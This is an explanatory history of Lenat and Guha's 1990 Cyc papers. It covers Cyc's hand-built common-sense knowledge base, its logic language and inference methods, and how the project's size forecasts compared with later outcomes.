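# The 1990 Cyc papers: "Cyc: A Midterm Report" and "Cyc: Toward Programs with Common Sense"

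## What the two papers are and why they were written

Cyc (the name comes from "encyclopedia") is an artificial intelligence project to write down everyday human knowledge in a form a computer can reason with. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984. In 1990, about halfway through a planned ten years, Lenat's group described the work so far in two overlapping papers. Lenat, Guha and colleagues' *CYC: Toward Programs with Common Sense* appeared in Communications of the ACM, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Lenat and Guha's *CYC: A Midterm Report* appeared in AI Magazine, the quarterly of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. The project began as a response to a weakness in expert systems, the most successful AI programs of the time.

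### Expert systems and their two bottlenecks

An expert system gives advice in one narrow field by applying rules that its builders collected from specialists. A typical rule has the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". One of the best known expert systems was MYCIN, a 1970s Stanford program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. Programs like it could do impressively well inside their field but fail near its edge in ways that no doctor would. In an example from John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1983), MYCIN is told that a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines, and it recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely be dead long before that. A physician would see that the diarrhea also needs treating. MYCIN had no rule for this and no way to detect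 that one was missing. AI researchers use the term "brittleness" for this tendency to fail in situations that the builders did not foresee.

The other weakness was how much work it took to supply the knowledge. The project's first paper, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd's *CYC* (1985), gives the example of a rule that someone might type into a medical expert system: if the doctor asks the patient "Do you have x?" and the answer is yes, conclude that the patient has x. The rule works in many cases, but it leads to a wrong diagnosis when a patient lies about insanity in the family, so somebody has to add an exception for things people lie about. Because the program contains nothing about lying, somebody also has to type in a list of those things (illegal drugs, country of birth and so on), may well miss a few, and must revise the list as what embarrasses people changes.

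Lenat and colleagues blamed what they called a "knowledge illusion". The rule looks sensible to people because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. To the program, the names in the rule are arbitrary symbols, so replacing "AskedInInterview" with F083 would make no difference.

### MCC and the start of Cyc

Lenat and colleagues thought the remedy would need a decade of funding. They had found an unusual backer, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) of Austin, Texas. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* traces MCC to 1982, when ten American computer and semiconductor companies, alarmed by Japanese competition, agreed to pool money for research. Each paid a one-time fee of $500,000 for shares. MCC was the first for-profit research consortium in the United States, according to the IC² Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*. It had thirteen members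 by the time Communications ran *Cooperation is key*, an interview with MCC's president, the retired admiral B. R. Inman. Members got a three-year head start in using the results of the research.

The National Academies' *The Government Role in Civilian Technology* (1992) describes MCC as chartered largely in response to Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project, a government-sponsored program in artificial intelligence. The same source puts the consortium's budget at about $55 million a year, almost all of it private money.

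Lenat and Mary Shepherd began work on Cyc there in 1984. They had concluded that programs would not acquire common sense by learning or reading unless they already had a large stock of it, which people would have to enter by hand. In a retrospective also titled *CYC*, Lenat (1995) recalled that they knew they had "little chance of success" but saw no alternative to trying.

### The 1985 proposal, and some vocabulary

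In 1985, Lenat and colleagues planned to spend the next decade building one large knowledge base, the store of statements from which a program reasons. They expected it to ease both bottlenecks. When people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on more general knowledge, and a program with general knowledge could do the same. Adding new knowledge would also get easier, because a person could usually find something similar in the system, copy it and change what was different.

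They took their material from one-volume desk encyclopedias. The first article they tried was the three-sentence entry on coke, the fuel, in the *Concise Columbia Encyclopedia*. It describes coke as a hard, gray, porous, carbon-rich substance that is left over when bituminous coal is heated without air and is used in blast furnaces to extract metal from ore. Their work on this entry helps explain the vocabulary of the 1990 papers.

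Cyc first needs a named item that statements about coke can be attached to. By 1990 the group called this item a *unit* (in 1985 they said "frame"). A *slot* is a two-argument relation that links a unit to a value. For example, the slot "color" links the unit Coke to the value Gray. The resulting statement, that coke is gray, is an *assertion*, and the group came to measure the knowledge base mainly by counting assertions. Another slot records that coke is a kind of solid fuel. Solid fuels form a *collection*, a category whose instances in this case are the individual lumps of fuel in the world. The *ontology* is the whole set of categories and relations the system uses to divide up the world.

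Getting the ontology right took several tries even for coke. The team first gave coke a hardness of "High". When they tried to answer questions with that value, they noticed that coke is hard compared with coal but not with steel or diamonds. So they replaced the slot with one for hardness relative to other solid fuels, and later merged that into a general slot for any magnitude relative to things of the same kind.

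After encoding what an article stated, the team moved each fact up to the most general unit for which it held. For example, they wrote a long description of irrigation and found that nearly all of it was true of transporting in general. After moving those facts to the unit for transporting, they quickly added units for evaporation, cloud formation and rain, since each is a case of transporting with its own source, destination and energy supply.

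Then, for each fact, the team wrote down the common sense a reader would need to understand it. To understand the coke article, for example, a reader must already know that half a lump of coke is still coke, and that people run an industrial process because they value its output more than its inputs. Lenat and colleagues had not expected so much of this unstated knowledge to concern economics and human motives. They also looked for facts a reader would need to follow the article from one sentence to the next, and collected questions that a reader ought to be able to answer. A wrong answer from Cyc would point to a missing fact or method of reasoning.

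The team meant to treat about 400 articles this way, each of a different type. A staff of 10 to 50 *knowledge enterers*, people who write assertions into the system by hand, would then add the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing. For example, an enterer adding Britannia metal would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differed between the two alloys. Lenat and colleagues estimated that the whole job would take about 150 person-years, at one paragraph per person per day.

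That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that most of the common sense would turn up in the first few hundred articles. In the fall of 1985, the average new article still required dozens of new common-sense units. The authors guessed that the rate would settle at about one new unit for every ten articles after the first few thousand. To their credit, they also acknowledged that if the rate did not fall, they would need new tools and perhaps a new way of organizing the knowledge to keep it from "continuing to explode in size".

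How would any of this help with the doctor's question? Suppose the expert types in the same rule, and Cyc prompts for the meaning of each term. The expert points to "Querying" as the general kind of thing that asking in an interview is. This one link is all that Cyc holds about interviews. Now someone requests a list of the ways in which such a question can fail, and the lookup runs as follows:

1. Cyc finds no such list stored under interviews, so it turns to the definition of the slot, which gives a recipe for computing one.
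2. Following the recipe, it collects the steps that make up asking a question from the more general units above it, including communicating and remembering.
3. It gathers the constraints recorded on those steps. Communication requires that the recipient can understand the message and that the sender wants to send it. Remembering has to be accurate.
4. It negates each constraint.

Cyc produced six exceptions to the rule. For example, the patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer, or not wanted to tell the truth. Nobody had to enter a special fact about patients who lie. Cyc could also rank the exceptions to some extent. A doctor is unlikely to mislead a patient deliberately, for instance, because patients receive a service from doctors.

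The example is attractive but small. The authors displayed only the few units this rule needed. They conceded that a fuller knowledge base would generate more and more exceptions, each less likely than the last, so the program would have to decide when to stop. The example shows how general knowledge could repair a narrow rule. It doesn't show how well the method would work in a knowledge base thousands of times larger, which they could find out only by building one.

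### The two papers of 1990

"Cyc: Toward Programs with Common Sense", by Lenat, R. V. Guha, Karen Pittman, Dexter Pratt and Mary Shepherd, appeared first, in the August 1990 issue of Communications of the ACM (volume 33, number 8, pages 30 to 49). "Cyc: A Midterm Report" followed in the Fall issue of AI Magazine (volume 11, number 3, pages 32 to 59), dated September 15.

The later paper is fuller, and Lenat and Guha explained in its first note that a shortened version of portions of it had appeared in Communications. The two are therefore best read as longer and shorter versions of the same account, and a claim's appearance in both does not independently confirm it. Both argue that AI needs a very large store of "human consensus knowledge", a phrase in both abstracts, and describe the language the group used to write that knowledge, the methods of inference and the contents of the knowledge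 base.

The abstract in Communications arranges the technical material under two headings. The *epistemological level* is a form of the knowledge base, close to ordinary logic, in which people state what they want Cyc to contain. The *heuristic level* holds the same knowledge in special-purpose structures that make inference fast. The AI Magazine abstract also covers the environment in which the staff built the knowledge base and the group's expectations for the next five years, with an argument for how and why the project might then conclude.

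Sources list the midterm report's authors in different orders. AI Magazine's contents page for the issue puts Lenat first, while dblp, a bibliographic index of computer science, puts Guha first. "Lenat and Guha 1990" and "Guha and Lenat 1990" can therefore refer to the same paper. They can also refer to the two men's 1990 book, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*, which describes the project at much greater length. AI Magazine reviewed the book in the same issue. Applied Artificial Intelligence reprinted the midterm report in 1991, in volume 5, number 1, on pages 45 to 86.

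### What an encyclopedia leaves out

Lenat and Guha also used the midterm report to correct a common misreading that Cyc would be an electronic encyclopedia. They wanted it to contain something closer to the complement of an encyclopedia, the things an encyclopedia's writers assume every reader already knows.

The 1985 paper gives a good example from McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader gathers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. Neither sentence states this, and an encyclopedia would have no reason to. To infer it, a program must contain the facts that people must be alive to react to an event, that they must witness it or hear of it, and that news of famous people travels, especially to their rivals. If Napoleon's barber had died on the island that day, nobody would expect Wellington to have heard. Lenat later gave even plainer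 examples: you have to be awake to eat, and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Such facts are hard to find in print because stating them to another adult would be confusing or insulting.

The misreading is understandable, though, because the project took its name from the word "encyclopedia". In 1985, Lenat and colleagues had already defined common sense as what an encyclopedia assumes its reader knows, but they also planned to enter the encyclopedia itself, all 30,000 articles of it. The 1990 correction therefore narrowed the group's own published plan as well as clearing up other people's confusion. It also made progress harder to measure, because a team encoding a desk encyclopedia can count the articles it has left, but nobody has a list of what an encyclopedia's readers already know.

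## The authors' case: common sense entered by hand, in a language built for it

Lenat and Guha began the midterm report by claiming that no formalism or computer architecture would remove AI's need for a great deal of knowledge. Most of that knowledge goes unwritten, including what an encyclopedia's readers already know, so they concluded that people would have to enter it, at least at first, one assertion at a time.

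### Why not let the program read or learn?

Lenat and Shepherd had already ruled out reading and learning as a way to start. Lenat's 1995 retrospective has the clearest account of why. A program that doesn't already have common sense can't read well enough to pick it up from reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if the sentence ends "because they advocated violence", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is identical, so a reader must already know something about police and demonstrators to tell which is meant. A program might also have to translate into Japanese a sentence in which Mary pours water into a kettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her teacup. Japanese has no single word for liquid water, so the program has to know that the first water is cold and the second hot.

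Lenat thought machine learning had the same circular problem, because "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". In 1985, Lenat and colleagues had supported their copy-and-edit method with a similar idea from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI: people learn about a new thing by relating it to something familiar. A program with an almost empty knowledge base has little to relate a new thing to.

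The Cyc group argued for entering common sense by hand first, and expected reading and learning to take over once the hand-built knowledge base was large enough.

Entering facts by hand is more practical than it sounds, because one general statement can replace millions of specific ones. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, described how this worked in practice. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a critic of purely statistical AI.) The staff looked at ordinary sentences for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" were replaced with "roof", it would refer to the barn. The reader must know that horses have heads and barns don't. Before entering such a fact, the staff generalized it as far as they could. "Different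 horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". To tell apart the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, Cyc would have needed on the order of a hundred million statements that one kind is not another. The staff instead gave it the Linnaean classification and a single rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

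The argument for manual entry has a gap, though. What people write can contain evidence of a fact that nobody states, and the staff found their facts by looking for such evidence. The sentence about the horse's wet head, for example, is evidence that horses have heads. A program that could collect such evidence from billions of sentences would not need anyone to state the fact. No such program existed in 1990, and Lenat still wrote in 1995 that statistics could not settle questions like the one about the police. By 2023 Lenat and Marcus granted that language models trained on text were ahead of Cyc in breadth and speed. They still thought that year's models were unreliable on unstated facts. ChatGPT, for instance, had given them a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe.

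### From frames to logic

If people are going to type in common sense, they need a language that can express it. Cyc's first language, in 1984, used frames, the units with slots that the group had filled in for coke. Frames are convenient for simple facts like "coke is gray" but quickly get awkward for more complicated ones.

Lenat and colleagues ran into trouble early with the sentence "Grebes have small wings" (grebes are diving birds). They found six possible readings, depending on what the wings were compared with, such as a meterstick, other water birds' wings, or the grebe's other body parts. The intended reading was that a grebe's wings are small for its body, by the standard of water birds. Every reading relates four things (the animal, the part, the quantity measured and the value), but a slot relates only two. The group got around this by creating six different slots and packing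 the part, the quantity and the value into one entry.

Other statements had no such workaround. A frame could not express a disjunction, a statement that one thing or another is true. If Fred is in Austin or Dallas, neither city is the right value for his location. Frames also could not express quantified statements, which say that something holds for all things of a kind or for at least one. Lenat and Marcus give a pair of sentences that show why this matters: "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". They look alike, but all Swedes share the king and they don't share the mother. In logic the difference is the order of the quantifiers:

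- There is an x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king: (∃x)(∀y) king(x, y).
- For every Swede y, there is an x such that x is y's mother: (∀y)(∃x) mother(x, y).

Cyc's inference was also limited. Lenat and Guha admitted that as late as 1987 Cyc could not infer "not A" from "if A then B" and "not B". Told that rain in the night makes the grass wet, and that the grass is dry, it could not conclude that there had been no rain. The early system ran rules as an expert system does, only from conditions to conclusion. Read as a logical statement, "if A then B" rules out A being true while B is false, so a program can reason from either end.

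The group therefore moved CycL, the language it used to write Cyc's knowledge, toward first-order predicate calculus, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". It also added extensions, including some for statements about other statements. These made it possible to write sentences like "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", which Lenat later listed among those that were awkward to express in frames.

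### Two levels

The more a language can express, the slower general methods of reasoning in it become. Most builders of knowledge bases compromise between expressiveness and speed. Lenat and Guha tried to avoid this compromise by storing the knowledge twice, at an epistemological level designed for expressiveness and a heuristic level designed for fast reasoning.

People and other programs deal only with the logical sentences of the epistemological level. A program called the "tell-ask" translator converts what they tell Cyc into whichever special structures of the heuristic level fit it. It also converts their questions, and the heuristic level then looks for an answer. Programmers can therefore replace a slow method at the heuristic level without rewriting the knowledge.

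Yuret (1997), in *Epistemological level / heuristic level distinction*, part of a review of Cyc, traces the distinction to a 1969 paper by John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. They separated two requirements for a reasoning program: it must be able to express what needs to be expressed, and it must reach common conclusions efficiently. One language need not meet both requirements. The 1990 book by Cyc's builders still described a system split between a frame language, chosen for speed, and a logical language, needed for whatever the frames couldn't express. Yuret blames this split on the builders not appreciating the distinction until after design had begun.

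### Why the certainty scores went

Almost nothing in common sense is true without exception, so Cyc needed a way to mark statements as likely. Expert systems commonly attached a number to each rule, and at first Cyc did too. Lenat and Guha used an example to explain why they gave this up. One knowledge enterer scores two assertions 95 and 94, meaning only that the first is a little more certain. Another enterer, working on something else, scores two assertions 94.4 and 94.6.

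The program can now compare any two of the four numbers. It will rank both of the second person's assertions below the first person's 95 and above the 94, although nobody ever made that judgment. With dozens of people scoring hundreds of thousands of rules, most of the program's comparisons will be accidents of this kind. Lenat added that people who build expert systems end up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places so that one rule will just override another.

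In the new scheme, an assertion is normally true by default, so Cyc accepts it unless there is a better reason to reject it. An enterer who knows that one assertion is more likely than another says so in a further assertion. Cyc uses numbers only where real statistics exist.

This is a good argument against made-up numbers but a weaker one against probability, and the new scheme has its own weakness. Lenat and Marcus describe how Cyc concludes that a parent watching a daughter's first step is smiling. The steps include "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". Each is usually true, but they warn that a long chain of such steps can lead to an error. If twenty independent steps each hold 95 percent of the time, all twenty hold together only about 36 percent of the time. A program that marks every step only as a default has no measure of how far confidence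 in the conclusion should fall.

### Defaults, and the case of Sam

How does a program reason with statements that have exceptions? The standard example is "birds fly". In ordinary logic, "all birds fly" plus "penguins are birds that don't fly" is a contradiction as soon as there is one penguin. Lenat and Guha used a device from McCarthy's work, a condition that stands for everything that might make the case abnormal. In conventional notation the formula is:

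bird(x) ∧ ¬ab₁(x) → flies(x)

This means that if x is a bird and x is not abnormal in respect number 1, then x flies. Only this rule uses that numbered condition, so a bird can be abnormal with regard to flying but normal with regard to feathers. Cyc may assume that x is normal unless it has information to the contrary.

A conclusion that rests on such an assumption is not a proof. Lenat and Guha called it an argument, and Cyc can have arguments on both sides of a question. What decides between them is the argumentation axiom. With the notation slightly simplified, it says that a statement p is true if:

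(∃a) [argumentFor(a, p) ∧ ¬invalid(a) ∧ (∀b) (argumentFor(b, ¬p) → invalid(b) ∨ preferred(a, b))]

In words, there is a valid argument for p, and every argument against p is either invalid or less preferred than that one. An argument is invalid if, for instance, it depends on assuming that something is normal when, according to Cyc's knowledge base, it isn't.

Lenat and Guha illustrated the method with an animal called Sam:

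1. Someone tells Cyc that Sam is a land animal. By default, land animals have legs. Cyc has an argument that Sam has legs and none that he doesn't, so it concludes that he has them.
2. Someone then tells Cyc that Sam is a snake. By default, snakes have no legs. Now there is an argument on each side.
3. Cyc compares them. The second argument relies on a more specific category, since snakes are one kind of land animal, and Cyc prefers the more specific argument. It withdraws its first conclusion and decides that Sam has no legs.

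Nobody had to correct the rule about land animals or list snakes as an exception. The axiom also covers the case where no preference applies. Neither argument then defeats the other, so the condition fails for both p and its opposite, and Cyc draws no default conclusion.

A program can examine only the arguments it has found, so Cyc has to treat those as "every argument against p". A new fact can therefore overturn an old conclusion. In ordinary logic, adding a premise cannot remove a conclusion. Logicians call reasoning in which it can "nonmonotonic".

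Around 1990 AI researchers disagreed about how a program should choose between conflicting defaults. In *The Representation of Defaults in Cyc*, Guha (1990) put the rules for preferring one default to another in the knowledge base, as assertions that staff could revise as better ideas came along. The logical mechanism could then stay simple and, Guha hoped, fixed. This is sensible engineering, but it moves much of the difficulty into the knowledge base, where somebody has to write preferences good enough to decide real cases.

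More than thirty years later, Cyc still ranked specific arguments above general ones. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, who lives in the Spanish city of Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but by their account most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, so Cyc infers that Fred does too.

### Making inference fast

The heuristic level gets its speed from patterns that turn up again and again. If you own a car, you own its steering wheel. As a logical rule, with "owner" linking a thing to the person who owns it, this is:

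(owner x y) ∧ (part x z) → (owner z y)

If y owns x, and z is a part of x, then y also owns z. (The formula printed in the midterm report ends in (owner z x), which would make x, not y, the owner of z.) Many other relations also carry over from a whole to its parts. If a car is in Austin, for example, so is its steering wheel.

Lenat and Guha called the pattern *transfersThrough*. In this case, ownership transfers through the relation between a thing and its parts. Once the translator recognizes this pattern in a rule, the heuristic level needs to store only which relation transfers through which, and a short piece of code written for the pattern makes the inference. To find out who owns the steering wheel, the code looks up what the wheel is part of and then who owns that. A general theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof by combining any statements that fit together, might try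 many useless combinations before finding those two steps.

Cyc had 20 such specialized reasoners by 1989. One later reasoner handles relations that chain together, such as physical location. It works out all the chains in advance, so it needs only one lookup to answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way.

For questions that fitted none of the special patterns, Cyc fell back on general inference. Lenat and Guha acknowledged that this was complete only for the Horn subset of the language. An inference method is complete if it can find every conclusion that follows from what it is given. The Horn subset consists roughly of rules with only positive conditions, joined by "and", and at most one positive conclusion. An example is "If x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z". "Ann is in the kitchen or the garden" falls outside the subset because it offers two positive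 possibilities. Suppose Cyc is given that statement, along with the rules that anyone in the kitchen is at home and that anyone in the garden is at home. It follows that Ann is at home, but a method complete only for Horn rules may miss this.

The new language could state disjunctions, which frames could not, but Cyc was not guaranteed to draw the conclusions that followed from them. Lenat later said the group had deliberately given up completeness for expressiveness and efficiency.

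Cyc's later history suggests that its specialized reasoners did nearly all of its useful reasoning. By 2023 it had more than 1,100 of them. When Cyc was too slow in a new application, the team showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided all those steps. The team often turned the answer into another reasoner, such as one for balancing chemical equations. In a footnote to Lenat and Marcus, Lenat wrote that the general theorem prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team had quietly turned it off about ten years earlier, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

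This supports the decision to separate the levels, since the team could remove the prover without changing the knowledge. But the prover also allowed Cyc, in principle, to use any statement that its language could express. Without it, Cyc can store an assertion that fits none of the specialized reasoners but can't reason with it.

### Microtheories

In the early years Cyc's staff tried to write each assertion so that it held everywhere, and put them all into one large pool. But even Lenat's example, that you can see people's noses but not their hearts, fails during heart surgery and in total darkness. Anyone who tried to write every such condition into every assertion would never finish.

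By 1990 the group had begun to use microtheories, sets of assertions that hold under stated simplifying assumptions, so that the rules within each one can stay short. Lenat and Guha gave the example of a naive theory of falling objects. It might ignore the air and have a rule that anything without support falls, which works for a dropped cup but not for a helium balloon. The theory's assumptions are stated in the knowledge base, so Cyc can in principle check whether they hold and use a more careful theory when they don't.

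The same move let the group stop looking for a single correct account of hard subjects. They settled for several limited theories of space, each good for some common kinds of question. Someone planning a long drive can treat a city as a point on a map, but someone asking what is inside the city has to treat it as a region. A theory that served every purpose would have been much harder to write and slower to use, and most questions would have needed only a fraction of it. They took a similar approach to substances, causality and persistence over time.

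Once Cyc has several theories, it needs a way to combine them. Under the solution Lenat described in 1995, when Cyc uses an assertion from one context in another, it has to bring along any assumptions that the two don't share. The statement about noses therefore doesn't cause a contradiction in a dark room, because Cyc adds the condition that there is enough light.

In 1990 much of this was still a plan. Lenat and Guha admitted that most of Cyc's knowledge remained in one very general theory, and that Cyc did only minimal reasoning about which parts of its knowledge were relevant to a question. The second limitation was serious for a system meant to become enormous, because each added assertion is one more that a search may have to consider. The group later addressed the first limitation. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of lasting contexts, and most of the daily work went into specialized ones for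 situations such as weddings and camping trips. By 2023 it had about 10,000 named contexts.

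## The size and timetable the papers claimed, and what followed

In 1990, Lenat and Guha reported that Cyc held over a million assertions and some 30,000 units. The units included 5,000 collections and about 4,500 types of predicate (relations such as "owner" or "color"). They expected Cyc to grow to roughly ten million assertions over the next five years.

Lenat and colleagues wanted the finished system to be larger still. In the abstract of the Communications paper, they described a knowledge base on the order of 10⁸ (a hundred million) axioms, which are assertions that people enter as given rather than ones the program derives. Even if all of its million assertions were axioms, the project had about one percent of that number halfway through its ten years.

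### Twenty-five assertions an hour, or 250

The group had budgeted two person-centuries of work for the ten years. A rough calculation (not Lenat and Guha's own) shows how heavily the plan depended on automation. If a person works 2,000 hours a year, 200 person-years come to 400,000 hours. The staff would then need to average:

- for ten million assertions, 10⁷ / 400,000 = 25 an hour
- for a hundred million, 10⁸ / 400,000 = 250 an hour, or one every 14 seconds

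Even the lower rate looks too fast for people who have to find an unstated fact, generalize it and write it in logic, and nobody could reach the higher rate by hand. The actual rates would have to be even higher, because the budget also paid for the programmers who built the language and the inference methods.

Lenat and Guha forecast that in the mid-1990s reading would overtake manual entry as Cyc's main source of new knowledge. Reaching a hundred million axioms therefore depended on a program that could understand ordinary text, which the group did not yet have.

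### "Good", "better" and "best"

Lenat and Guha described three levels of success. In the "good" outcome, hardly anyone would build on Cyc, but AI researchers would learn something from the attempt, perhaps including what was wrong with the whole approach. In the "better" outcome, the next generation of AI researchers would use Cyc's knowledge base in their own programs. In the "best" outcome, Cyc or something like it would be the foundation of the first true artificial intelligence, and by 2015 nobody would think of buying a computer without common sense.

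They answered "Yes" when considering whether they had a good chance of reaching "better". This was much more confident than the "little chance of success" that Lenat remembered having at the start in 1984.

Lenat and Guha could point to two early uses of Cyc. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, was using it in a program for computer sizing, or working out how large a machine a customer needs. A natural-language project at MCC was using it too. But Lenat and Guha admitted that the evidence of benefits was still anecdotal, and reviewers soon asked for something firmer. Both users also had ties to Cyc, Digital as one of its sponsors and the language project as part of the same consortium. Their use shows that people close to the project found Cyc worth trying, but it is weak evidence for a forecast about the whole field.

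### Where Cyc stood in 1995

MCC's ten years of funding was due to end in 1994. The consortium extended it to the end of 1995, according to the *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996), a guide for internet newsgroups last revised in September 1995. In January 1995 a new company, Cycorp, took over the work, with Lenat as its president.

Lenat's retrospective came out in November 1995, five years after the midterm report. By then the staff had entered about a million axioms by hand, using roughly 100,000 basic concepts, and Cyc had inferred and stored millions more. The work had taken a person-century, half the effort originally budgeted, at a rate of about five axioms per person-hour.

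So the tenfold increase had not happened in the hand-entered part of the knowledge base, which was about as large as the total Lenat and Guha had reported in 1990. The group hadn't used its full budget, but doubling the hours at the same rate would have given two million axioms, still far short of ten million.

Lenat now described a more modest plan. In the early 1980s, he wrote, the group had decided to craft a million axioms by hand as a "critical mass" that would let Cyc start learning by reading in the mid-1990s. By that account, the group had met its goal. But the 1990 figure was already over a million, and Cyc was still some years from learning by reading. Either much of that first million was not the kind of knowledge that counted, or a million was not enough.

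The transition had still not happened in 1995. Lenat wrote that the group was "now moving toward" it and that he had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years. The 1990 timetable depended on Cyc learning by reading. Whitten wrote that the reading program could translate some English into CycL but was not robust enough to read articles from a newsfeed and learn from them.

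Whitten's count was also much lower than Lenat's, at a little over 400,000 "significant" assertions and 30,000 terms. Words and parts of speech made up 15 percent of the terms, and proper nouns another 15 percent. The two counts are only two months apart. Whitten did not define "significant", which may account for part of the gap.

The change of language described earlier makes comparison with 1990 even harder. Whitten explained that before 1991 the team thought of the knowledge base as a set of triples, each made up of a unit, a slot and an entry. A million filled slots may contain less information than a million sentences of logic. Improving the knowledge base could also lower the total, because one general axiom might replace many specific ones.

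Lenat used a similar point to argue that the exact number of assertions was a "red herring". Cyc contained about a thousand occupations. A single assertion stated that any two of them are more or less independent unless one is a kind of the other, and about a thousand more recorded facts such as "Surgeons are doctors". The alternative was to add another million rules like "Surgeons are rarely masons", which would have made the count look far more impressive without adding to Cyc's knowledge.

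This is right, and it's a good reason not to judge Cyc by its size alone. But it also applies to the 1990 abstract's target of a hundred million axioms. If a thousand well-chosen assertions can replace a million, the number of axioms is a poor guide to how much common sense the finished system would have.

By 1995 there were more applications of Cyc. One prototype checked databases for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. Another retrieved pictures by their captions. Lenat also proposed a word processor that would catch a slip like "rest his bare toes on the warm rough wooden sock", where the writer meant "dock". An ordinary spelling checker accepts "sock" because it is a word, and a statistical checker would favor it because socks and toes often appear together.

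### Vaughan Pratt's visit

A demonstration chosen by a program's builders can't show how the program handles questions they didn't expect. In 1994 Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, visited the Cyc group with a long list of his own questions. A student paper, *CYC: Building HAL* (Stoffer, 2000), quotes a few. One is to find the difference in height between Tom and Harry, given the differences between Tom and Dick and between Dick and Harry. Another is whether Tom could be taller than himself.

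Pratt never got to ask them. The programmer Hal Finney summarized Pratt's report of the visit in a mailing-list post, Finney (2001), in *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*. By this account the questions were so far beyond what Cyc could do that Pratt and his hosts barely started on the list. They tried simpler things and found that its knowledge was very patchy:

- Cyc knew that bread was food but not that bread was not a drink. It had nothing to tell it that food and drink normally exclude each other.
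- It knew that lack of food causes hunger and that people can die of starvation, but it did not connect hunger with starvation.
- It knew how the planets compare in size but not how big any of them is.
- It had a fact about the earth's atmosphere but nothing about a blue sky.

The missing link between food and drink is the most damaging of these gaps. Not knowing a planet's diameter matters less, because the group never meant Cyc to be an almanac. But general knowledge about which categories exclude each other was supposed to save the staff from entering endless specific facts, as the Linnaean rule did for living things. Finney had the impression that Cyc knew a particular fact only if somebody had entered it.

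It was one short session, and the details are second-hand. According to Stoffer, Pratt also conceded that his expectations had been too high, but his criticism did not soften much with time. In Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), he recalled that Cyc knew soup came in eight-ounce quantities but not "that you die without food". By then the knowledge base was about three times as large. Pratt doubted that this would help, because he thought the premise was wrong and that researchers should work on a program's ability to reason rather than fill it with knowledge. Lenat attributed such views to "physics envy", a wish for an elegant equation of thought that would fit on a T-shirt. Until someone found one, he said, his way was the only way to give a computer common sense.

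Cyc did better in a Pentagon exercise in July 1998. The organizers gave the teams behind Cyc and a dozen other systems 300 pages of data to enter, then asked complicated questions. The company said that Cyc outscored all the others combined. Finney thought this was consistent with what Pratt had seen. Cyc was good at combining facts that its staff had just entered, but the exercise did not test whether it already had the common sense that nobody thinks to supply.

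Finney also wrote that, shortly before Pratt's visit, the group had shrunk the database by a factor of four by removing redundancies. According to Whitten's guide, the knowledge base did get smaller as axioms became more general, but the factor of four comes only from Finney's post. If that figure is right, the roughly half a million assertions Pratt encountered had been reduced from about two million. Cyc would then have grown since 1990, though by far less than tenfold, and the drop would reflect the removal of redundancies rather than failure.

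### Thirty million, but of what?

Later figures for Cyc's size come from company literature, journalism and reference sites. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a magazine profile of Lenat, gives 15 million. Knowledge (XXG), an online copy of Wikipedia, gives 24.5 million for 2017. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) advertised "tens of millions". The abstract of Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long archival history of the project, gives 30 million.

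| Year | Count | Unit of counting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | over 1 million | assertions | Lenat and Guha |
| 1995 | over 400,000 | "significant" assertions | Whitten |
| 1995 | about 1 million | axioms entered by hand | Lenat |
| 2001 | 1.4 million | assertions | Finney |
| 2002 | 1.5 million | assertions | Stanford Magazine |
| 2016 | 15 million | rules | *One Genius' Lonely Crusade* |
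| 2017 | 24.5 million | axioms, largely written by hand | Knowledge (XXG) |
| 2021 | tens of millions | rules | Cycorp |
| 2025 | 30 million | rules | Liu |

The figures in the second column can't be read as a single growth curve because, as the third column shows, they don't all count the same thing. Whitten used "rule" for an if-then statement and counted fewer than 30,000 of them. The 15 million "rules" of 2016 include plain truths such as "you can't be in two places at the same time". Liu's 30 million are called "rules" in one abstract and "assertions" in another, which the blog post *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes. A second article in the same Knowledge (XXG) gives about 24 million rules and assertions by 2017, "not counting 'facts'", so some of the totals may include "facts" that others leave out.

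Even so, no reasonable correction would change the main result. Liu puts the total effort at 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. That is ten times the labor Lenat and Guha had budgeted, and it produced less than a third of the hundred million axioms.

Thirty million assertions in four million hours is between seven and eight an hour, not much faster than the five an hour of 1995. The pace was slower in between. Stanford Magazine's figures for 2002, 1.5 million assertions and 600 person-years, work out to little more than one an hour. Between 2002 and 2025 the pace rose to about ten. These are crude averages, since many of the hours went into software and customers' projects. But Lenat and Guha forecast that reading would take over, which should have raised the number of assertions per hour enormously, and no such increase occurred.

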